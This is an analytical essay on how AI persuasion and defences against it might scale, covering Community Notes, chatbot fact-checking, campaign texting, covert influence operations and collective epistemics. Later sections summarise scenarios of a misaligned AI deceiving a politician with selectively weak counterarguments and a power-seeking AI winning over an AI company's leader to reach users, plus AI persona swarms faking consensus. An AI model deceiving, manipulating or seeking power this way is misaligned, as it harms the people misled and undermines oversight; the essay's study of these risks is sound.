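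X also lets AI write Community Notes, which human volunteers rate in the usual way. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a system that searched for evidence and wrote 1,614 notes from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

They coded "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. They then estimated how the AI notes' advantage depended on the rater's viewpoint, *v*, which is negative for raters on the left and positive for those on the right:

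AI's advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*²

A rater in the centre (*v* = 0) or moderately far to the left (*v* = −0.5) scored AI notes 0.10 higher, but one equally far to the right (*v* = 0.5) scored them only 0.01 higher. AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where an advantage might matter most for defending against AI persuasion.

X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones, even though the AI notes had better ratings. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score under X's scoring method. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

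AI has made Community Notes easy to write, but volunteers have no more time to rate them than before. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) treats raters' attention as a critical resource and describes software that sends them the notes most likely to succeed. Most of the AI notes that X displays are on posts where no human had proposed a note, so AI is extending the system's coverage.

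AI fact-checking may also be driving away the people it depends on. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that AI's share of displayed notes rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. It also describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that found that contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below their previous trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Other changes at X could have contributed. If AI checkers work best with evidence that people have selected, a decline in human fact-checking could eventually make them less accurate.

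### Learning about politics from chatbots

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 64.7% of 248,935 political messages users sent to AI were requests for information or an explanation. If the answers are accurate, these conversations could make people harder to mislead before any persuasion campaign reaches them.

Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with web search in randomised trials on 2,858 people in Britain. Chatbots made people more likely to believe true political claims and less likely to believe false ones, by about as much as web search did. This held across different issues, models and instructions. The researchers also estimated that 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election.

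This is reassuring about chatbots that people consult for information, but it doesn't show that AI has strengthened people's defences. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot ends up about as well informed as before. Someone who would otherwise not have looked anything up may learn more.

Users' own reports are weaker evidence. Most participants in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) felt that a voting-advice chatbot had improved their understanding of politics. But in the contests between AI and human persuaders, people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

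### Tools for reasoning

Some organisations are trying to build defences instead of waiting for general chatbots to provide them. The Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit that helps start new organisations, ran a fellowship in 2025 for people developing AI tools for human reasoning. Researchers at Forethought have outlined tools that would attach notes to any web page, highlight misleading rhetoric, trace a claim to its source or record how reliable a speaker has been.

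A record of reliability would give voters some of the feedback that persuaders already have. Software could check thousands of a commentator's predictions and show the results the next time he speaks. Like a personhood credential, the record would work as well against new arguments as old ones. But it would be little help with newcomers, or with disputes over values, where Dai's problem remains.

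These tools are mostly designs and early prototypes, and nobody seems to have measured whether they make people harder to mislead. Researchers could test this by giving a randomly chosen group one of the tools for several months, showing everyone in the study the same accurate and misleading arguments, and checking whether the tool reduced only the effect of the misleading ones.

### Who runs the checker, and who trusts it?

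Progress in AI models does not by itself favour either persuasion or defence. GPT-4o could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory by similar amounts, depending on a few lines of instructions. The balance therefore depends on which companies and campaigns use the models, whose answers people trust, and how people check those answers.

A company that controls a popular checker can change its answers for everyone at once. In May 2025, Grok briefly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The change was easy to notice because the replies were public and often off topic. A slight bias in answers about one politician would be much harder to notice, especially in private conversations.

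People may also choose AI fact-checkers that suit their politics. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok to check posts were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. In 13.6% of cases where both bots rated the same post, one called it true and the other called it false. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But when people knew a check came from Grok, their response depended on their party.

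More trust in AI would not solve the problem. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions. Each standard deviation of trust added 5.4 points to the estimated gap between the effects of promoting and debunking a theory. Frequent users of AI were harder to move, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes. Trust strengthens defences only if it follows accuracy, which requires regular tests by people who don't work for the company and who can examine the version the public uses. (Renault and colleagues found that the version of Grok available to software developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the one answering on X.)

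Persuaders also have fewer steps to take. A campaign can put a better model into its texting software and start sending messages. A defender with the same model has to persuade people to use it, and a system such as Community Notes must also wait for human approval. If only 6% of adults used a checker, even a perfect one would remove about 6% of the effect of a message that reached everyone. A checker built into phones, browsers or social media feeds could reach far more people, but the companies that own those products would have to choose to include it.

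## Would stronger tools change public belief gradually or suddenly?

Persuaders have the same difficulty as fact-checkers, because they can only affect people they reach. Their effect also wears off. Across a whole population, the average change in opinion is roughly:

average shift = share of people reached × immediate effect × retention

In the contests with human persuaders, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after about ten months. If 10% of a population had one such conversation, the average shift after ten months would be:

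0.10 × 1.9 = 0.19 points

Given the uncertainty in the 1.9, the true figure could be from 0.04 to 0.33. No ordinary poll could detect such a change. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, then by the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a change of 0.19 points would take about 400,000 people in each of two polls (16 × 30² / 0.19²).

The table changes one part of the example at a time:

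| Version of the example | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| 10% of people have one conversation | 0.19 |
| 1.7% have it, like the voters Ace Parsi's campaign texted | 0.03 |
| 40% have it | 0.76 |
| 10% have it, measured straight afterwards | 1.29 |
| 10% have ten conversations, each adding half as much as the last | 0.38 |
| 10% have ten conversations, each adding as much as the first | 1.90 |
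| 10% have it, but a rival with equally good AI reaches 8% | 0.04 |

Repeated conversations could make the largest difference, but nobody has properly measured their effect. Ten conversations might persuade someone little more than two would, because the AI runs out of new arguments, or they might keep a belief alive that would otherwise fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists the effect of repetition as a question for future research. It also notes that digital content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so a campaign may gain more by reaching new people than by improving its arguments.

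Rival campaigns don't cancel out completely unless they reach equal numbers of people. In the last row, the side that reaches more people still gains 0.04 points. If both sides' AI became twice as persuasive, that side would gain 0.08. Equal improvements in both sides' tools therefore help whichever side already has the larger audience.

A small average effect can still matter in a close election. About 1 in 25 Americans in the 2024 election experiment came to support the chatbot's candidate after talking to it. If 10% of voters had the same kind of conversation just before polling day, the candidate might gain the support of 0.4% of voters.

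### What it costs to persuade a voter

Sending a text costs a campaign a few cents. KPBS's *The new robocall* (2024) estimated that texting all of San Diego's likely voters would cost $15,000 to $20,000, compared with $170,000 to $200,000 for a mailing. But few people reply. Vector Political told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts during the 2026 campaign and held over 35,000 conversations.

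At 4 cents a text, each of those conversations would have cost about $3.40 in messages. If they were as persuasive as the ones in the 2024 experiment, each new supporter would cost about $86 in messages. Parsi's higher response rate would bring this down to about $58. These figures exclude the vendor's fees, and the costs per supporter hold only if people who answer a campaign's text are as easy to persuade as paid volunteers.

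Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, made a more careful estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but concluded that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. Their chatbot ran on Claude 3.5, which was about as persuasive as a campaign ad. Chen and colleagues later found that newer models persuaded roughly 40% more people than an ad did. If newer models also persuade 40% more people than Claude 3.5 for the same money, the cost falls to between $34 and $53. That saving would give campaigns a good reason to switch to AI, but it would not transform an election by itself.

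Expanding AI texting could also make it less effective. Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024) cites an estimate that Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022, or about 50 per phone. Vector's 3 million texts are 0.02% of that. At Vector's rate, all 15 billion texts would have started 175 million AI conversations, more than one for every two Americans.

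In practice, the rate would probably fall as voters grew tired of the messages. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that texting worked until campaigns overused it. An AI agent can keep talking for hours, but only with people who want to, and even now few do. Vector says that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which is 0.5% to 2% of everyone it contacts.

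### AI ads in the November 2026 midterms

Campaigns took up AI-generated ads quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that spending on them rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The increase would be very large even if the project missed most of the earlier ads.

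AI-generated political ads had no obvious effect on the election results. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money spent on them supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The Democrats won a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas, although his opponent's campaign had released an AI-generated video of him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

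But an election result can't show how the Republicans would have done without the ads, and they might have lost by more. The polls make a large swing in the final days unlikely, but ads that had run for months would already have affected the polls. The strategists who told NHPR that the ads were not pivotal were giving their professional judgement, and nobody had measured the effect.

The midterms were also a poor test of the most persuasive tools. Many of the ads used AI to create absurd scenes, such as a Trojan horse full of left-wing politicians. One voter remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake", but couldn't recall any details. In experiments, AI persuades best by giving people a lot of information in conversation, which a short video can't do. The jump in spending shows that campaigns can adopt a new tool within one election cycle, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if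 they adopted a more persuasive one.

### Covert operations with few real readers

Governments and their contractors also use AI for covert propaganda. OpenAI reported on five such operations in 2024. None rated above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures an influence operation's impact from 1 to 6 (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, 2024).

Operations in 2026 mostly had the same trouble finding an audience. A Chinese operation tried to exploit Americans' worries about energy prices and new data centres, but OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that its material had spread much beyond its own activity. Before the midterms, the network analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles, according to CNA. The Russian operation Doppelgänger targeted the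 United States, Israel and France at once with more than 50 fake accounts, more than 1,000 bots and over 150,000 posts, a volume that is easy to automate but does not guarantee readers.

Some operators instead try to reach audiences that others have already built. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 news stories for small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August the company banned Russian accounts that were promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

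AI assistants can also give propaganda an audience. A video that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct appeared the day after early voting began in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims. A propagandist who gets a popular assistant to repeat a claim doesn't have to build a following, and voters may trust the assistant more than they would trust the propagandist. Talarico won anyway, so the episode is better evidence that propagandists have a new way to reach voters than that it influences them.

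All these reports share a bias, because companies can only describe the operations they catch. An operation with a large audience should be easier to find, but one that worked through private messages might have persuaded many people without anyone reporting it.

### Reasons to expect gradual change

Campaigns usually compete for limited attention against rivals who can buy the same tools. Adoption also takes time. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (The American Prospect, 2025) cites a trade survey which found that most American political consultants' firms already used AI regularly, but much of this was routine work. Tech for Campaigns said AI had cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals by a third. A year later, Katie Harbath, a technology consultant who once worked for Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were still "very much in the experimental stage"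 with AI conversations.

Large technological jumps also seem to have been uncommon in the past. The research group AI Impacts searched for them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, measuring each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on at least one measure, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Because the group was looking for jumps, the rate across all technologies is probably lower than its examples suggest.

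Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress is only a rough guide for persuasion, because when progress is slow, even a modest improvement equals many years of it. If persuasion improves only as fast as models grow, a sudden doubling of the best models' effect would count as a jump of nearly ten years.

The examples also show where a jump might come from. The telegraph sent messages in a different way instead of making ships faster. Similarly, a doubling of persuasive power seems more likely to come from something unlike a single text conversation, such as an assistant someone uses every day for years.

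### Overhang and unequal access

Kokotajlo suggested that persuasion tools might have an overhang, meaning people could already build much better ones but have held back because of ethical objections and risk. Once the cost and risk fell far enough, someone would build them and others would follow, and several years' worth of progress might arrive in a single year.

Some evidence suggests that an overhang exists. The UK's AI Security Institute bars researchers from sharing most transcripts from the contests with debaters and canvassers, partly because anyone with both the transcripts and the changes in people's attitudes could use them to train persuasive models. Companies with popular chatbots have far more conversations, and could ask users for their opinions before and after some of them.

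Known methods leave little room for a sudden increase in how persuasive a single conversation can be. In the 2025 experiments, using a model trained on past conversations to choose replies made companies' models only slightly more persuasive. Training on millions of conversations might add more, especially if it rewarded changes in belief that lasted for months, but no published experiment has tried this.

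The overhang in reach looks larger. In a survey reported in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), 20% of American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and 40% had already received election details from an AI search summary. If biased summaries moved those 40% by 1 point each, the average voter would move by 0.4 points. That is twice the shift in the original example, and it would take one software change and no texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached hundreds of millions of people in days. So the company that runs a trusted product could have a sudden effect even if its AI were mediocre at persuasion, whereas a campaign has to win its audience one reply at a time.

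Unequal access could cause another kind of jump. In the table, a campaign whose rival reaches 8% of people gains 0.04 points. If the rival lost access to its AI, the gain would rise to 0.19, nearly five times as much, without any progress in AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that richer campaigns might get the best systems, or that AI developers might decide which positions their models will argue for. It adds that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals.

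In 2026, Republicans were already spending far more than Democrats on AI ads, and people in the industry told KERA News that Republicans were also adopting AI faster in general. The gap was mostly a matter of choice, since Democrats could have bought the same tools. A lasting imbalance would require one side to have something the other couldn't buy or copy.

### When an idea starts to spread by itself

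Persuasive conversations can also affect people who take no part in them, because participants pass ideas on. Kokotajlo argued that a tool that made an idea spread 10% better would be a big deal. This is mainly true of ideas already close to spreading by themselves.

Suppose that 1,000 people hold an idea, and that each passes it on to an average of 0.95 others and then stops. The number of new carriers shrinks at every step. After 20 steps, it is:

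1,000 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 360

If better wording raises the rate by 10%, to 1.045, the number grows instead:

1,000 × 1.045²⁰ ≈ 2,410

Below a rate of 1, the idea eventually dies out, and the total number of people who ever carry it is 1,000 / (1 − rate). The table shows what a 10% improvement adds from different starting points:

| Rate before | Rate after | Total carriers before | Total carriers after |
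|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.045 | 20,000 | Keeps growing until it runs short of new people |

So the same improvement in a tool might reach 11% more people or ten times as many. This is the clearest way steady progress could have sudden effects. An experiment that measured only the people who talked to the AI would miss these effects, because the extra carriers never took part.

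Most ideas seem to be far below the threshold. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein studied how content and products spread in seven online settings and found that the vast majority of chains were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. For a typical message, a 10% improvement would therefore add only a few people. But someone who used AI to try thousands of messages would be more likely to find one of the rare ones near the threshold.

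An idea that crosses the threshold may still spread slowly. At a rate of 1.045, going from 1,000 new carriers per step to a million takes about 157 steps. If each step takes a day, that is five months. If it takes a week, it is three years, which leaves time to respond. The idea could also fall back below the threshold as it ran out of receptive people or as critics answered it. A correction that reduced sharing by only 5% would be enough to stop this idea.

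### Faking a consensus

AI accounts could push an opinion over a threshold by making it look more popular than it is. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, coordinate with each other and adapt to people's replies. Older bots mostly repeated the same messages, which made them easier to find.

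Suppose 1,000 people comment on a forum and 300 of them support a policy. If an operator adds 400 fake supporters, 700 of the 1,400 accounts support it, and a 30% minority looks like half the forum. Getting all 400 accounts through American phone verification would cost about $100.

An experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2018, suggests how this could change real people's behaviour. They paid members of small online groups to agree on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on one, a few people working with the researchers began to insist on another. They could get everyone else to switch when they made up about a quarter of the group, but smaller minorities failed.

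Politics differs from this game, in which players earned money by matching each other and it made no difference which name they chose. Someone who opposes a tax usually has reasons that don't disappear when others support it. But what people are willing to say in public depends more than their beliefs do on what they think others will accept, so a fake consensus might silence opponents long before it converted them.

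Operators would also need to get their accounts into conversations between real people. Doppelgänger and the Chinese accounts on X mostly failed at this, whereas the University of Zurich's AI accounts did it on Reddit for months. The Zurich experiment was small and the forum's members were there to debate strangers, so it doesn't show that this would work everywhere. Still, operators' main obstacle seems to be getting people to talk with their accounts, and AI is good at conversation.

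### What happens when both sides invest more?

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe considered a more general version of this problem, asking what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investments together. In their examples, which include invasions and cyberattacks, growth often favours the attacker at first and the defender later. When both armies are small, an invader can find a gap in the border's defences, but a large enough defending army leaves no gaps.

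A simplified version of the argument applies to persuasion. Suppose that there are 1,000 misleading arguments that would work on voters, and that each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given one. Defenders can prepare an answer to every argument they find. The number that only the persuaders find is then 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*):

| Chance of finding each argument | Arguments that only persuaders find |
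|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 10 |

If AI raised the success rate of both sides' searches from 10% to 50%, the persuaders' advantage would nearly triple, even though neither side had outpaced the other. If the rate kept rising to 99%, the advantage would almost vanish. A slow takeoff could therefore be most dangerous in the middle, and people who lived through the first half might wrongly conclude that defence was hopeless.

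Persuasion may never reach the later stage, however, because news constantly supplies material for new misleading arguments, and a good answer to one of them helps only the people who hear it. By contrast, a program has a limited number of security flaws, and a company can send a fix to every user. Defenders would gain most from the later stage on familiar subjects such as vaccine safety, where the same arguments keep coming back, and least on breaking news.

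### What if defences copy persuasion tools after a delay?

Suppose instead that every improvement in persuasion leads to an equal improvement in defence two years later. This illustrative model measures both on an arbitrary index, with persuasion at 10 in year 0. Persuasion gains 2 points a year in one version and grows by 20% a year in the other.

| Year | Gap with steady progress | Gap with accelerating progress |
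|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 14.4 − 10 = 4.4 |
| 6 | 22 − 18 = 4 | 29.9 − 20.7 = 9.1 |
| 10 | 30 − 26 = 4 | 61.9 − 43.0 = 18.9 |

With steady progress, the gap stays the same. With accelerating progress, it more than quadruples in eight years, even though defenders' delay stays at two years. To keep the gap at 4.4 in year 10, defenders would have to cut that delay to about five months. Laws and school courses can't respond faster than that, though some other defences already can.

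The conclusion depends on whether we measure the ratio of defences to persuasion or the gap between them. In the accelerating version, defences are always 69% as strong as persuasion, so the ratio stays constant while the gap grows. The gap matters more if unanswered persuasion adds to people's false beliefs, while the ratio matters more if defences block a fixed share of what reaches people.

If persuasion instead improved by 10 points overnight, the gap would widen by 10 points at once and close again two years later. That would be long enough to affect an election, but most of the damage would be temporary unless someone used the two years to weaken the defences or gain lasting power.

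So far, the persuasive power of language models seems to have grown fairly steadily, apart from one-off changes of method. This fits the constant gap better than the widening one. The models' general abilities have grown much faster. If their persuasive power started to grow that fast, the accelerating version would become more plausible.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Since a shift of 0.19 points is too small for polls to detect, researchers would need to watch for other signs:

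| Measurement | More likely if change is gradual | More likely if change is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per persuaded voter | Falls modestly between elections | Falls several-fold within one |
| Replies to AI texts | Become rarer as campaigns send more | Stay as common as volume grows |
| Repeated conversations | Each adds less than the last | Effects add up or grow |
| Access to the best tools | Rivals catch up within months | One actor stays far ahead for years |
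| Covert AI accounts | Mostly attract each other | Real users repeat what they say |
| Users of one AI assistant | Opinions barely change after an update | Opinions move together after an update |

An experiment on repetition would probably be the most informative, because the estimates in the table at the start of this section differ fivefold depending on whether the effects of ten conversations add up. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk with the same persuasive AI either once or every month for a year, then compare the two groups' attitudes at the end of the year.

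AI companies could measure the last item in the table more easily than anyone else. They often release an update to a random sample of users first, and could survey those users and a control group about a few political issues before releasing it to everyone. With 16,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, they could detect a shift of about 1 point.

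## What would a shift mean for collective epistemics?

A society's ability to find out what is true depends on whether people can still change their minds for good reasons, whether they believe accurate reports, and whether someone who spots a mistake can get others to listen. A change in average opinion does not show whether that ability has improved or declined. Researchers and commentators have suggested several outcomes. People might believe too readily what their own side or their own AI tells them, or they might believe almost nothing. In the most hopeful outcome, AI replaces worse sources and leaves the public better informed.

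### Fewer ideologies, or ones that are harder to leave

Kokotajlo expected ideologies, including religions and political movements, to use persuasion tools to win converts and keep existing members. If all ideologies had equally good tools, the balance of power between them might not change. But he thought larger ones would get better tools, because they have more money and data and the tools improve with use. He predicted a rapid move to fewer and more powerful ideologies. These might also split less often, since whoever controlled the tools could give every member the same message.

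In the comments on his post, he added that many people would use the tools on themselves to become more faithful believers. Since no ideology is right about everything, this would strengthen their mistaken beliefs as well as their correct ones.

In a comment collected in *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, Sam Clarke suggested that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became "stickier", or harder to leave. This would still make debate harder and leave fewer sources that people on different sides trust. Kokotajlo replied that perhaps he had been wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies.

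A simple model shows how the two predictions differ. Suppose that ideologies A and B each start with half the population, and that 4% of each side's members switch to the other every year. The table shows what happens if both sides, or only A, use persuasion tools to halve their losses:

| Members who switch each year | A's share after 5 years | A's eventual share | Average time a member of A stays |
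|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of A, 4% of B | 50% | 50% | 25 years |
| 2% of A, 2% of B | 50% | 50% | 50 years |
| 2% of A, 4% of B | 54% | 67% | 50 years |

In the second row, neither side gains ground, but people change their minds half as often. In the third, A comes to dominate, but this takes decades. If A's tools also doubled its conversion rate, to 8% of B's members each year, A would have 62% of people after five years. Unless the tools are that powerful, a takeoff lasting a few years would probably make people less likely to leave their ideologies well before it reduced the number of ideologies.

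American party loyalty leaves little room for either change. Between 2011 and 2017, only about 5% of Americans switched the party they leaned towards, so halving that rate would have kept another 2% or 3% with their party. Newer movements have more to gain because their members come and go more easily.

By making persuasion easier, AI could also increase the number of ideologies. Printing helped Protestants break with Rome and then split among themselves. Barnes observed that American journalists, academics and artists lean well to the left of the typical citizen, so populist movements are short of skilled writers. AI could do that writing. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about AI systems that seek power, expected more people to compete for influence if AI made everyone persuasive, which would spread power more evenly. Another feared that the few people who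 own the most expensive AI would gain most of the power.

Kokotajlo's prediction seems most plausible where a government controls the tools and can silence its rivals, and he thought democracies might be at a major disadvantage to autocracies. But such a government may not need AI that wins arguments. In 2017, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Most praised the country or changed the subject, and few argued with critics. Language models could already write such posts cheaply in 2020.

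### Communities that shut out other people's arguments

Barnes was more worried about isolation. Ideologies that urge their followers to spread them and to raise children in them tend to grow, but parents pass on their beliefs imperfectly. Highly persuasive AI could help them do so much more reliably. Parents would also have reason to fear everyone else's AI, which might talk their children out of the family's religion or politics, so parents might allow only approved AI systems into the home. In Barnes's extreme case, this produces completely isolated groups that can't cooperate or reason together about moral questions.

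This could happen even if AI were not very persuasive, as long as people believed it was. News that AI has beaten champion debaters might frighten some parents into blocking it, whether or not it could change their children's minds.

Barnes cited surveys from 2016 in which about 25% of people in Britain and 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy or upset if their child married a supporter of the opposing party. An AI tutor could give such parents more control over what their children learn than choosing a school does. But people's behaviour may be less extreme than their survey answers. Barnes noted that marriages between supporters of different parties were not obviously becoming rarer.

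In a 2020 experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch CNN for a month instead. The viewers learned about events that Fox had covered less, and some of their political attitudes became more moderate. This suggests that a community that blocked outside sources completely would lose this kind of correction. But few people seek it out even now, which is why the researchers had to pay the viewers.

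A family that rejected all outside AI would give up help with medical questions, legal forms and work, so most people would probably use the same assistants as everyone else for practical tasks and filter only what they heard about religion and politics. They could still cooperate on many things, but not easily on the questions they disagreed about most.

### When people dismiss real evidence

If anyone can make a convincing fake, a guilty person can more plausibly claim that real evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at Detroit's airport. Many people had filmed the crowd, so reporters could easily refute him. A secret recording with one source would be harder to defend.

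Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, then read invented responses from the politicians, such as an apology or a claim that the story was misinformation. Calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or saying nothing, and it worked on supporters of both parties.

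The denial worked mainly against written reports. It had little effect when participants saw a video of the misconduct, and it did not lower their general trust in the media. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap, so denials may now work better against video.

Fakes can also cause distrust directly. In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video more often left people unsure whether it was real than deceived them, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

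When most news is accurate, general suspicion makes people reject far more true reports than false ones. Suppose someone sees 1,000 reports, of which 950 are true, and believes 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. He ends up with 760 true beliefs and 15 false ones. If he becomes more suspicious and believes a quarter fewer reports of each kind, he loses 190 true beliefs and avoids about four false ones. This might still be worthwhile if those four were dangerous, but usually he would do better to learn which sources to trust.

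Distrust could at least limit persuasion. People who assume that strangers online are bots may go back to talking mostly with friends, whom a propagandist can't easily imitate. So far, though, labelling arguments as AI-written has not made people discount them.

### Relying on an adviser that is usually right

People could also come to trust AI too much. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI system tries to convince him, falsely, that his longtime adviser is undermining him. The AI has been right many times, and he once ignored it and suffered badly for it. His chief of staff and a think tank seem to confirm the story, but both relied on AI. When he asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

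The essay assumes a system that is much more capable than today's and is trying to deceive. It claims only that such a system could persuade people of slightly crazy things, such as that the adviser is disloyal, not that 1 + 1 = 3. But its point about incentives does not depend on deception. If the AI is usually right, a politician who checks all its output will work more slowly than a rival who doesn't, so the politicians who succeed may be the ones who check least. Governments are already adopting AI systems. In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

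A commenter objected that the problem here is deference to a competent adviser, not persuasion. The distinction matters for defences. Teaching the politician to recognise manipulative arguments would not help, because he accepts the AI's advice without needing much of an argument. He needs another source that doesn't depend on the same AI.

Reliance on one source can make a group less accurate even when it makes every member more accurate. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote is very reliable if voters are each somewhat more likely to be right than wrong and make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question:

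| How people decide | Chance that each person is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 60% | 98% |
| All follow one AI | 90% | 90% |
| A third follow each of three AIs with independent errors | 90% | 97% |

Following one AI cuts each person's error rate from 40% to 10%, but makes the majority five times as likely to be wrong. With three AIs instead of one, the majority regains most of the lost accuracy. The first row is too optimistic because real voters share news sources and prejudices. The third row probably is too, because companies train their models on much of the same text. The comparison still shows why a test of individual accuracy could miss a collective decline.

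Several studies suggest that AI can make people's ideas more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that short stories were better but more similar when their writers could get ideas from a language model. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media was good for society. A writing assistant that favoured one side influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. If everyone used the same assistant, it would influence all their opinions in the same direction.

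Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI models and their users could form a feedback loop, in which models learn beliefs from people and repeat them to users, whose writing then helps train later models. In real conversations with OpenAI's models, they found that the range of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits the theory, but the drop could also have happened because users changed how they used the newer models. Nobody seems to have shown that AI has made a whole population's political beliefs more uniform. Assistants that agree with their users could even drive people further apart.

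### Power for the companies that supply the models

Dependence would also give power to the companies that control the AI. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, influence could become more concentrated even if every campaign had access to the same model. The supplier could still decide which positions the model would argue for, and so give some campaigns an advantage over others. Most people would welcome GPT-5.2's tendency to argue against conspiracy theories when told to promote them, but a company could use the same kind of training to weaken its model's arguments for taxing the company.

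Customers could switch suppliers if they noticed. A campaign that tested two models might well find that one argued the campaign's case badly. An ordinary user who asks for a neutral summary has less reason to compare models, and may never see an argument the assistant left out.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI system seeking power for itself might start by winning over the head of an AI company, which would give it access to the company's products and, through them, to almost a billion people. A friend of the author objected that societies, unlike computers, notice strange events and push back. The author replied that dictators such as Lenin overcame this resistance by waiting for a crisis, and that an AI could back many ambitious people at once and support those who made progress. But the argument relies on examples of dictators who succeeded, and most would-be dictators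 fail. It also concerns AI far more capable than any tested in persuasion experiments.

### When accurate AI replaces worse sources

Persuasive AI could also leave people better informed, because it persuades largely by giving them information. Whether it does depends on which sources it replaces. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. A chatbot whose claims are 85% accurate would better inform someone who had relied on a 60% accurate talk show, but not someone who had relied on a 95% accurate newspaper.

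The amount of information also matters. After coaching, the champion debaters made about four and a half checkable claims per conversation, up from about three, while AI made about 37. If 95% of a debater's claims and 80% of the AI's were accurate, a listener would hear about four true claims and hardly any false ones from the debater, and about 30 true claims and seven false ones from the AI. He might learn far more from the AI, but he would have no easy way to tell which claims were false. He could also lose track of which claims matter most.

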